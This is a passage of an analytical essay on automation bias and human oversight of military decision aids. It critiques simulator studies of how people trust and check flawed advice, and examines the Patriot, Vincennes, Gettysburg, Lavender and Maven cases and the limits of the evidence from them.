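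Each person did 50 problems unaided, then 50 with an aid whose advice was always right, then 200 with advice that was right 80% of the time. The researchers had told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. Average accuracy was 83% without the aid, 94% when its advice was always right and 89% when its advice was right 80% of the time.

The 89% overall accuracy combines a large gain on problems with sound advice and a large loss on problems with wrong advice. If participants did as well on the sound recommendations in the last stage as they had in the error-free one, their accuracy on the 40 problems with wrong advice must have been about 69%, 14 points worse than with no advice. This estimate is rough, since one more point of accuracy on the sound recommendations would lower it by four. A headquarters that judged the aid by overall accuracy would buy it, and would be right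 to on these numbers, but would not learn that the aid also led people into mistakes.

The researchers were looking for a genetic difference and had selected participants with particular variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. The group that did better when the advice was wrong had also checked it more often. This result is useful even if the genetic explanation is wrong, because it shows that a simple button can record how often people check.

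The task had time pressure but no continuing battle. A new map appeared after each answer or after 10 seconds, and a bad choice had no consequences on the next one. Cockpit simulators are closer to continuous work.

### Trust and use in the cockpit

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested whether pilots' stated trust matched what they did. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours each, complete four five-minute trials on a computer. With a joystick in one hand and a mouse in the other, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, handled communications and monitored systems, all at once. They could hand any of the four tasks to automation, either on their own initiative or by accepting an offer that appeared when their performance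 slipped. The researchers set the automation to be about 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

Aviators who used the automation more scored better but did not find the work easier. Those who said beforehand that they were inclined to trust automation gave it higher trust ratings after each trial. Use of the automation depended on the kind of task, and neither trust measure predicted it. Aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

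This agrees with the result at West Point, where attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. But 17 people are too few to show that trust and use are unrelated. Even if the measured correlation between the initial questionnaire and use were zero, the true correlation could be nearly 0.5.

The aviators also used the 70% and 90% versions about equally. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both seemed good enough to take over some of the work, but the aviators may also not have noticed the difference. They had only five minutes at a time, and the researchers had made the automation less reliable by changing how promptly and precisely it worked, which is harder to notice than a plainly wrong answer. The study reported how much the aviators used the automation, but not how often they caught its failures.

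Scielzo and Lin (2025) used a more realistic cockpit in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, a study presented at I/ITSEC, an American conference on military training and simulation. The 28 participants sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Half were military pilots, and the rest had hardly flown. Each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes within a two-hour session.

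In every mission the software gave each of five radar tracks a confidence score, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. Some tracks were decoys, and some scores were misleading. Participants could check a score by opening the data from each aircraft, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, and a panel blinked if they had not entered a rating for 45 seconds.

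Trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions that Scielzo and Lin class as having a good system and 2.4 in the two with a bad one. Participants also complied less with the bad system, so they were not approving whatever appeared. Scielzo and Lin conclude that participants based their trust on the system's accuracy early in a mission and adjusted it little when accuracy later changed.

That conclusion depends on the order in which participants met the errors, and the paper gives two different orders.

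| Mission | Order in the design table | Order in the results | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 wrong, then 2 right | 3 wrong, then 2 right | Low |
| 2 | All right | All right | High |
| 3 | All wrong | 3 right, then 2 wrong | High |
| 4 | 2 right, then 3 wrong | All wrong | Low |

If the design table is correct, participants trusted a system that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right. Scielzo and Lin would surely have commented on such a strange finding, so the order given in the results is more likely to be correct. Even in that order, mission 3 had more good advice than mission 1, and it came earlier. The evidence for anchoring is therefore only suggestive. A cleaner test would give both missions the same number of errors.

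The trust ratings on the tablet had no significant relationship with performance. Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with compliance, at 0.48. But good advice raises both trust and compliance, so the two will rise and fall together across missions even if trust has no effect on compliance. To show that it has an effect, researchers would have to give the same advice to people who trust the system to different degrees and compare how often they follow it.

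CAE USA, a simulation company, funded the study and employed both researchers, whose aims included validating a trust measure from their own earlier work. The simulator's realistic metal shell also interfered with the wireless wristbands, and much of the physiological data was lost.

A face-matching experiment suggests that trust questionnaires may have some use. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants judged whether pairs of faces matched, with help from a simulated recognition system that made two errors. Without help, those who trusted the system and those who did not both averaged about 1.6 right out of two on other pairs that it was programmed to get wrong. On the two pairs shown with its wrong answers, the 130 who trusted it averaged 1.06 and the 30 who did not averaged 1.33. The difference between the groups was only just significant (*p* =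 0.044), and people who noticed an error had good reason to report less trust. Still, trust may help to predict whether people correct a system's errors, even if it doesn't predict how much they use the system.

### What two hours leave out

The aviators at the Army laboratory worked under conditions rather different from a night shift in a command post. They had medical clearance to fly, had consumed no alcohol in the previous day and no caffeine in the previous 16 hours, and got a two-minute seated rest between trials. The laboratory had sound reasons for these rules, since it was also recording physiological data.

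People's attention declines long before they are exhausted. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites evidence that people cannot sustain close attention for hours and get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals over time. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are worst at catching errors when they are using a generally reliable system, doing several tasks at once and nearing the end of a shift. A two-hour simulator session can give participants several tasks, but it can include the end of a shift only if the researchers recruit people who have just worked one.

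Habit takes longer to develop than fatigue, and a simple calculation suggests how much longer. Suppose an officer starts out treating every possible error rate for a planning tool as equally likely. After *n* sound plans in a row, she should estimate the chance that the next is flawed at 1 in (*n* + 2). That is about 8% after ten plans, 2% after 50 and 0.2% after 500.

Suppose that checking a plan takes ten minutes and catches any flaw, and that acting on a flawed plan wastes five hours. Checking then saves time on average as long as the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 30 (10 minutes out of 300). She reaches that point after 28 sound plans, and an officer who cared only about saving time would stop checking from the next one onwards. Participants in the F-16 study received only 20 recommendations. A staff receiving ten plans a day would reach 28 on the third day. If a flawed plan wasted 50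 hours instead, that officer would stop checking after about 300 plans, or a month.

Real officers don't calculate like this, and when lives are at stake the harm a bad plan could do may always justify a check. But a sensible person may behave differently in the fourth week than on the first day. A short session tests people while they still have good reason to be careful. It is worrying if they follow bad advice even then, but people who catch it might still miss the same error a month later.

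An officer who stops checking a tool's plans also stops learning how reliable the tool is. A flawed plan that does no visible harm looks like another success, so the officer's confidence keeps rising. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a study in which people classified vessels and had no other task, suggests that busier operators might stop tracking a system's performance and fall back on their earlier judgement of it. If so, a staff that learned to trust a tool during a quiet week might not revise its opinion in the middle of a battle, when the tool's data was getting worse.

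### The chance of seeing no error

Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong (1 − *p* in the earlier notation). If errors are independent, the chance that a participant sees *n* recommendations without an error is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Share of advice that is wrong | 5 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
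| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

If a tool is wrong once in a hundred times, 61% of participants would get through 50 cases without seeing an error. In a study of 20 people, only about eight would see one and could therefore show whether they defer to flawed advice. If the tool is wrong once in a thousand times, an average of one participant would see an error, and there is a 37% chance that none would. An expensive, perfectly run study could therefore report high trust and excellent results with little or no evidence of how people respond to flawed advice.

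Longer sessions raise the chance that a participant sees an error, but only slowly. Each participant would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error from the tool that errs once in a thousand cases. At three minutes per case, that is 150 hours in the simulator.

Researchers therefore add errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a prominent example from medicine, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

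These are alarming numbers for people doing their own job. They don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the 80% includes the help that readers got from right ones. Measuring the harm would require a comparison with the same readers working unaided. But the study does suggest that experience offers only partial protection, so colonels may not catch all the errors that cadets miss.

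Studies that seed errors present a much less reliable tool than the one they are meant to represent.

| Study | Recommendations per person | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 250 | 40 | 16% |
| Scielzo and Lin | 20 | About 10 | About 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 50 | 12 | 24% |

By comparison, the Air Force rated only 3% of the best tool's plans in DASH-3 as unsound.

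Some researchers keep errors rare, which limits what their experiments can show. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* used a simulated face-recognition system that made only two errors in each condition, to keep its accuracy near that of modern systems. Most participants failed to overturn these errors. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% under high time pressure, 45% under medium and 31% under low. The smaller fall under low pressure fits the researchers' prediction that hurry makes oversight worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only two errors per condition, the experiment could not settle whether the prediction was right.

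### Only one first failure

Adding errors also changes the people under study. A participant who has seen only good advice from the tool learns from the first error that it can be wrong. If a researcher plants 12 errors, only the first of her 12 responses shows how she reacts to an error while she still thinks the tool is sound.

Averages can hide this. If every participant in a study followed the first three wrong recommendations, learned from them and rejected the other nine, the study would report that people followed bad advice 25% of the time. In a war, errors might be weeks apart and nobody announces them, so the more relevant figure would be the share of participants who followed the first wrong recommendation, which in this example is 100%.

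Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tested how people respond when an aid first fails. Participants used the aid repeatedly while it worked correctly. The experiment then compared two kinds of first failure, in which the aid either gave wrong advice or gave none when it should have. This design captures the response to a first failure, but it uses most of the session for trials that only build confidence.

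Measuring how people respond to an AI's first failure also requires many more participants. Each person can experience only one first failure, so 20 participants provide only 20 observations, however long they stay. If half of them follow the bad advice, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 27% to 73%.

It is less clear how long the lesson lasts. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, people in a virtual street decided when to cross in front of a vehicle that signalled with an external display. The display first failed on the 19th trial in which it was on, and failed again on the 26th. Trust fell sharply from the preceding trials both times, so it must have recovered somewhat in between. In the F-16 study, Scielzo and Lin also thought that each new mission reset participants' trust, though a staff in a long campaign doesn't get the cue to start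 afresh that a new simulator mission gives.

If caution fades quickly, researchers could plant several errors in a longer trial, spaced widely enough for confidence to return. These studies offer only weak support for the idea that caution fades quickly, because they mainly show that trust ratings recover. A person might say she trusts a system again but keep checking it, or say she is more sceptical but use it as before.

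Even people who have seen an aid make several errors still follow much of its wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid advised participants to manoeuvre left or right, and recommended the worse option on eight trials. Participants followed it on 57% of those trials (*d* = 0.57 in the earlier formula) and on 75% of the trials when it was right (*a* = 0.75), so they could tell good advice from bad, but not well. A version of the aid designed to be more transparent did not help them reject the errors. They followed its wrong advice 61% of the time and the ordinary version's 51%, a difference that could easily be chance.

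### Steady accuracy and immature prototypes

Users may defer more to a tool with steady accuracy than to one with the same average accuracy that varies more. For example, one tool might be right about 95% of the time every day, while another is almost perfect for a week and then has an afternoon in which a third of its plans fail. That afternoon is a vivid reminder to the second tool's users that its accuracy can change, and it gives them a reason to keep checking. Users of the steadier tool may settle on a level of checking, probably a low one, and have nothing to make them reconsider.

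A laboratory result loosely fits this idea. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes with help from aids of high or low reliability. When they worked with one kind of aid at a time, the aid made them more efficient on difficult problems. The gain was less apparent when the two kinds came up in random order. People seem to get more from an aid once they know what to expect of it, but the same expectation would make an unexpected error harder to catch.

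Military trials mostly test the variable kind of tool, such as the two-week-old programs that the Air Force tried in Las Vegas. Someone who has just seen a program recommend an infrared weapon for use through cloud will read its next recommendation with some care. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that air traffic controllers felt more confident of managing without automation after imperfect support than after reliable support. Operators who test a faulty prototype may likewise be more prepared to do the job themselves than those who later receive the finished version.

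An organisation that sees operators catch a prototype's errors may conclude that human oversight works, then improve the tool so much that operators no longer catch the errors that remain. The improvement may still be worthwhile, because the number of flawed recommendations that people act on is the number made multiplied by how often people follow them (*q* × *d*). The results per 100 recommendations, using invented figures for three situations, are as follows.

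| Situation | Flawed advice (*q*) | Share of it followed (*d*) | Flawed recommendations acted on, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, wary users | 20% | 30% | 6 |
| Finished tool, trusting users | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Finished tool with jammed or false data, users still trusting | 20% | 90% | 18 |

As long as it stays accurate, the finished tool is much safer than the prototype, even though its users catch almost none of its errors. When an enemy jams its sensors or feeds it false reports, users who have learned to trust it act on three times as many flawed recommendations as the prototype's users did, at least until they notice the change.

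A trial could look for this danger by giving a staff a long run of good advice from a mature or simulated tool, then lowering its accuracy without warning. With a simulated tool, the trial could start before the real one is finished. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study only believed they were using an AI product. But a simulation might miss the effect of how the real tool words its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that generative models make automation bias more likely because their fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A staff may find errors in a well-written operations order from a language model harder to see than a wrong number on a screen.

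## Records from combat

Unlike participants in a simulator, crews in combat know that a wrong decision can kill people. When a decision goes badly enough, an official inquiry may reconstruct what the software displayed and how the crew responded. The best-documented cases come from air defence, where crews had minutes or less to decide whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. The systems in these cases did not draft plans, but they gave crews output that could be wrong or misread.

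### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft from the ground, destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when one battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). With about a minute to decide, the crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which asks an aircraft's transponder to reply, got no answer, and fired.

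This was a commission error, but the battery's crew had complied with the rules of engagement. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and not just the known Iraqi threat. The airmen didn't know that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed its flight path.

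Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. This time three groups of operators made the same mistake. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery reached the same conclusion. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and the centre ordered the launch. The summary did not explain why the operators were fooled, but two batteries running similar software may misread the same aircraft in the same way. Three reports are much better evidence than one only if they are independent. A staff that asks one AI tool to check another has a similar problem.

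The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

That ratio changes how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In a heavy attack with 200 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be false. The level of trust that is right for the heavy attack is therefore far too high for Iraq, even though the software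 is the same.

Patriot also did its main job. By the board's account, none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces, and crews who doubted every alarm might have let one through. The board was more critical of the IFF system, whose poor performance "has been seen in many training exercises". It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem, which remained when the forces went to war.

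### Bias and ordered reliance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes Patriot's operators as biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The British board wrote that Patriot crews "are trained to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The CSET report uses nearly the same wording, but presents as a bias what the board described as a training policy.

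Ordered reliance means accepting a machine's output because rules, orders or training require it. One way to distinguish it from individual bias is to ask what a perfectly calibrated person would have done under the same rules. A member of the battery that shot down the Tornado might have thought there was a 30% chance that the classification was wrong and still fired, because the rules allowed it and a real missile would have hit the battery within about a minute. An experimenter watching this crew would record deference to flawed advice, but that would not be evidence that anyone had overestimated the machine.

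The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training operators to be more sceptical may reduce bias, but it will do little if the rules still call for them to fire. Narrower classification criteria and stricter rules of engagement would have protected the Tornado even if the operators had trusted the system too much.

Orders to rely on a machine are often sensible. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer handles the launch better than a pilot does, and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. With Patriot, the Army's mistake was to base its instructions on a different kind of war.

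After years of practice, it is harder to tell whether an officer trusts a system out of bias or because of orders. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". An officer who has always trusted the system under orders may keep trusting it when her orders allow her to refuse. In some of the 2003 incidents, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The engineering psychologist John Hawley later led an Army effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant. The summary of his report, Hawley (2017), attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

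*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the cause earlier, in how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot accident, the computer tracked missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not prioritise it because they doubted soldiers would run the system that long. Greater scepticism among operators would not have fixed the clock or the code, and an inquiry that looks only at the last person to touch the controls will miss this kind of cause.

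### Aegis in 1988 and 2024

The US Navy's counterpart to Patriot is Aegis, a shipborne system that tracks air threats and guides missiles towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the Army's doctrine favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy's favoured those of its sailors. Under the Navy's approach, the cruiser USS Vincennes still shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a gun battle with Iranian boats on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard.

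The CSET report says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew reported it as military and descending. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues say that the crew rejected the system's output, and they use the case to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) supports only part of this account.

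The investigation does support the claim about altitude. The ship's sensors collected accurate data, but in about the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending. Three others on watch also believed this, though perhaps not independently. The investigators could not reconcile a descent with the recorded data.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system detected the airliner's civilian transponder signal, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both civilian and military signals, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. An operator labeled the airliner an F-14 after picking up a military signal, apparently from another aircraft on the ground at the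 same airfield. He needed to adjust the equipment by hand to keep interrogating the airliner as it moved away.

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate altitude data and gave too much weight to a genuine signal that belonged to another aircraft. The display design may have contributed, since the chairman suggested that the large screens should show whether a contact was ascending or descending. Algorithm aversion is a poor description of the case because nobody on the ship considered a machine's recommendation and rejected it.

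He also doubted that either error was decisive. He wrote that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain had less than five minutes to deal with it. But the captain might have waited longer if he had known the aircraft was climbing. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Navy's leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis. The finding that the sensors worked suited them, but the recorded data makes it more credible than the Navy's word alone.

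In a more recent case, the equipment was at fault too. On 22 December 2024, after an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a returning F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. A second missile from the ship narrowly missed another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently and that the sailors on duty did not know it was not working.

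In both the Gettysburg and Tornado cases, a friendly aircraft appeared on screen without the signal that would have identified it as friendly. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted in the CSET report, instructed sailors that if time was short and they had no correct IFF response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule is another form of ordered reliance, and it works only while the equipment does, because sailors following it would treat a friendly aircraft's missing reply as evidence that it was an enemy.

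The investigators still held the Gettysburg's captain responsible, judging that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command also cited a "lack of forceful backup", meaning other sailors did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem extended well beyond one cruiser, and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. The captain and the software can both be at fault, and blaming only one would lead to the wrong repair.

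### Lavender in Gaza

The public evidence on Israel's targeting systems in Gaza consists largely of journalism and official denials. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, software that flags people as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied that it let a machine choose its targets, and said analysts had to examine each one independently.

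In a footnote to the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues write that the first account's claim about decisions in seconds "was likely incorrect", citing a later article, from 2024, by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

A footnote that relies on one article is not enough to decide between the two accounts, and they conflict less than they seem to. A commander may decide that a certain level of confidence is enough to put someone on a target list. An analyst may then spend 20 seconds on each name because the commander has already made the larger decision. In that case, the short review would reflect a procedure and would be little evidence of how much the analyst trusts the software.

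If the 20 seconds were the whole human review, nobody could have examined the underlying intelligence independently, but the figure is much less alarming if they were the last step after other people had spent hours on the file. A log showing who opened each file, and for how long, would be better evidence than further testimony from officers with grievances or from an army defending its conduct.

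### Maven in the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System is US software that combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively against Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, write that it got information to senior commanders for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days. They consider such software key to how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

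This account is about speed. It gives no figures for how long people spent reviewing Maven's output, how many targets they refused, or how many recommendations were wrong, and it mentions no investigation into whether officers relied on output they should have rejected.

If a target goes from detection to decision in ten minutes, the final review can have taken about ten minutes at most. But much of the old delay may have come from waiting for messages, retyping coordinates and finding the right officer, so removing that work could leave more time for judgement. Some targets may also have been studied months before the war, in which case the ten minutes cover only a final update.

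A fast targeting process can increase destruction even without bias or mistaken targets. Shereshevsky, a co-author of the Israeli experiment, and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have often refrained from attacking every lawful target, sometimes simply because they lacked the capacity. Software that supplies many more targets weakens that restraint. An inquiry would miss this effect if it checked only whether each target was lawful, or only whether officers had caught the machine's errors.

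### What inquiries leave out

The public summaries of the 2003 shootdowns do not give the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified. If it misclassified only the two that it destroyed, crews acted on wrong classifications every time, and *d* was 100%. If it misclassified 40 and crews recognised 38 of the errors, *d* was 5%. The two losses are consistent with either rate, and an error that the crew recognises does not lead to a board of inquiry that would record it.

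Knowing that a decision ended badly also affects how investigators judge it. Those who investigated the Gettysburg incident knew from the start that the aircraft was friendly. If the captain had fired on the same evidence and hit a cruise missile, the Navy might never have examined his reasoning. Inquiries are therefore much more useful for identifying possible causes, such as a missing code or an unreported fault, than for estimating how often crews defer to a machine.

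Secrecy limits the public record. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. The Navy withheld the names and punishments of those responsible for the Gettysburg shootdown. Secrecy is only part of the problem, though, because the Defense Science Board heard detailed briefings on the Patriot incidents and still wrote that "there is often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

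Even a complete record could not show that the machine made people's judgement worse, because it would not show how the same people would have judged without it. With an older radar, the crew that shot down Flight 655 might have plotted the aircraft's path by hand and noticed that it was climbing, or they might have detected it later and had even less time to think. The comparison is even harder for Patriot, because a crew without automation might be unable to stop a ballistic missile at all.

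In a separate report on decision-support systems, CSET recommends that military units appoint officers to document the software's flaws and users' mistakes. This would improve the record, especially if the officers also logged the errors that users caught, because a log of mistakes alone would repeat the selection problem on a larger scale.

### Rapid approvals and reluctant survey participants

In the survey experiment with Israeli military personnel, participants were less willing to approve a strike recommended by software than one recommended by human intelligence officers. The reports from Gaza describe people approving the software's targets in seconds. These findings seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. The survey compared approval for two sources, whereas the reports describe how fast people approved targets from one. If analysts approved 90% of Lavender's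 targets but would have approved 95% of the same targets from a human officer, they would still be averse to the algorithm by the survey's measure.

The tasks may also have differed. The participants were most reluctant when a strike would cause high collateral damage. An analyst who only has to confirm that a target is a man is not weighing civilian deaths, though someone else may do so later. People who would hesitate to approve a whole strike may not hesitate over that one step.

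Orders are a plausible explanation because people can follow them despite their doubts. A survey participant who distrusts the software can refuse to approve a target without annoying a commander or missing a quota. In wartime, the same person might approve the target while distrusting the software just as much. The Patriot inquiries show that an army can train people to trust a machine and write rules that lead them to act on its errors, but they are not evidence that the Israeli army did so.

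The number of targets alone would not force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. At Shereshevsky's hypothetical rate of 50 targets a day, spending 20 seconds on each would take about 17 minutes in total. Ten analysts on eight-hour shifts could spend more than an hour and a half on each target. A much larger flow of targets or a much smaller staff would leave less time for each, but armies decide how many people to assign and how many targets to demand.

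Habit could also lead reluctant users to review targets quickly. Survey participants met an unfamiliar system briefly, while an analyst at war may use one every day, long enough to stop expecting it to fail. Records of review times could help separate the effects of habit and orders, because habit should shorten the time per target gradually over the first weeks, while an order should shorten it on the day it takes effect, for experienced and new analysts alike.

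Participants may have been more cautious because researchers were watching. This explains the gap less convincingly, since a general wish to look responsible should have reduced approvals from both sources. Participants would have to have wanted to look wary of machines in particular. But being watched could explain why people in the survey took more care overall than analysts did in Gaza, if they did.

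Finally, the 20-second figure may be wrong, or true only of a few analysts during a few weeks and not of the whole army. If so, there may be no conflict with the survey to explain. But the survey can't show that the figure is wrong, because reluctance among people who were free to refuse is not evidence of what others did under orders.

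## From volunteers in a test to commanders at war

Participation was voluntary, and 236 of the 529 West Point cadets invited by email completed the survey. When they could check the AI's advice, they followed wrong advice about 8% of the time. Applying that figure to officers in combat requires assumptions about the cadets who didn't complete the survey, how cadets differ from commanders, and how a survey differs from a war.

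### The cadets who did not answer

Kahn and colleagues write that recruiting from a compulsory course gave them a representative cross-section of the academy. This is true of the 529 cadets they emailed, but the 236 who answered (44.6%) selected themselves. A cadet who volunteers for a 12-minute study in return for a tiny course bonus is probably conscientious, interested in AI or worried about grades. Conscientious cadets might check the wing shapes more carefully, while keen users of AI might follow it more readily, so it isn't clear which way self-selection pushes the result.

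Its possible size is easier to work out. Respondents make up 44.6% of the 529 cadets, so their 8.3% error rate contributes 3.7 percentage points to the rate for the whole group. The other 55.4% could add between 0 and 55.4 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.7% to 59.1%.

| Assumption about the 293 who did not answer | Rate of following wrong advice among all 529 |
|---|---|
| Same as the respondents (8.3%) | 8.3% |
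| Same as the public (18.2%) | 13.8% |
| No assumption | Between 3.7% and 59.1% |

Both ends of the last range are implausible, but the survey can't show which values in between are more likely, so any narrower estimate depends on a judgement about the missing cadets. For the whole group to do as badly as the public, the 293 missing cadets would have to follow wrong advice about 26% of the time, more than three times as often as their classmates who responded. That seems unlikely, so the finding that cadets did better than the public probably holds despite the low response rate, though the figure of 8.3% is less certain.

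Researchers also select among the people who do turn up. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 145 people recruited online agreed to take part. The researchers dropped 16 of them from the analysis, leaving 129. Three of the 16 had said that photographs of two plainly different politicians showed the same person. Dropping them was normal practice and can't have made much difference. But inattention affects whether people notice a machine's mistakes, and an army at war can't exclude everyone who is inattentive.

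A unit may pass through several more filters before it reaches an AI trial. Headquarters needs a unit that isn't about to deploy. The unit's commander has to agree to the disruption and, given a choice, will probably send officers who are comfortable with software. Sceptics and overworked staffs can drop out at each step. Enthusiasts may accept the tool's plans too readily, or they may have used it enough to know where it goes wrong. Either way, if the army then issues the tool to everybody, many of its users will be people who would have avoided the trial.

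### Cadets and commanders

The cadets averaged just under 23 years old. Kahn and colleagues defend studying them partly by arguing that the Army draws its leaders overwhelmingly from West Point, so a cadet is more likely than most people to become a general. That makes the study more relevant to the Army of the 2040s than to today's. It also doesn't capture the effects of the two decades of experience and promotion boards that come before a cadet could become a general. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, officers from other services, and people in mid-career or later, who they say could be more or less prone to bias.

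Experience should help a colonel recognise a bad plan, although the results for radiologists in Dratsch's study suggest that its benefit is limited. Her position makes the task harder because she often starts from a recommendation that her staff has already read, tidied and endorsed, whereas a cadet in the experiment made an initial judgement of the aircraft before seeing any advice. Suppose her staff passes on half of the flawed plans it receives, and she approves 90% of those. The headquarters then acts on 45% of the flawed plans. Her 90% approval rate mostly reflects trust in her staff, which an experiment on one person and one algorithm doesn't measure.

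Political scientists have a similar problem, because ministers and generals seldom have time for experiments. Joshua Kertzer therefore collected studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on a political elite, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers. After correcting for the number of tests, he found that the groups responded differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons (11.7%). He also argued that many differences in political attitudes between elites and the public come from who the elites are, not from their expertise. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes that part of his abstract with approval.

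This seems to support testing cadets in place of commanders. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that the result held under many changes to the method. They also found that most of the experiments had no clear effect on either group. Only 28 treatments detectably changed the public's answers, and only 30 changed the elites'. This is a reason for caution, because the two groups will appear to respond alike when an experiment affects neither.

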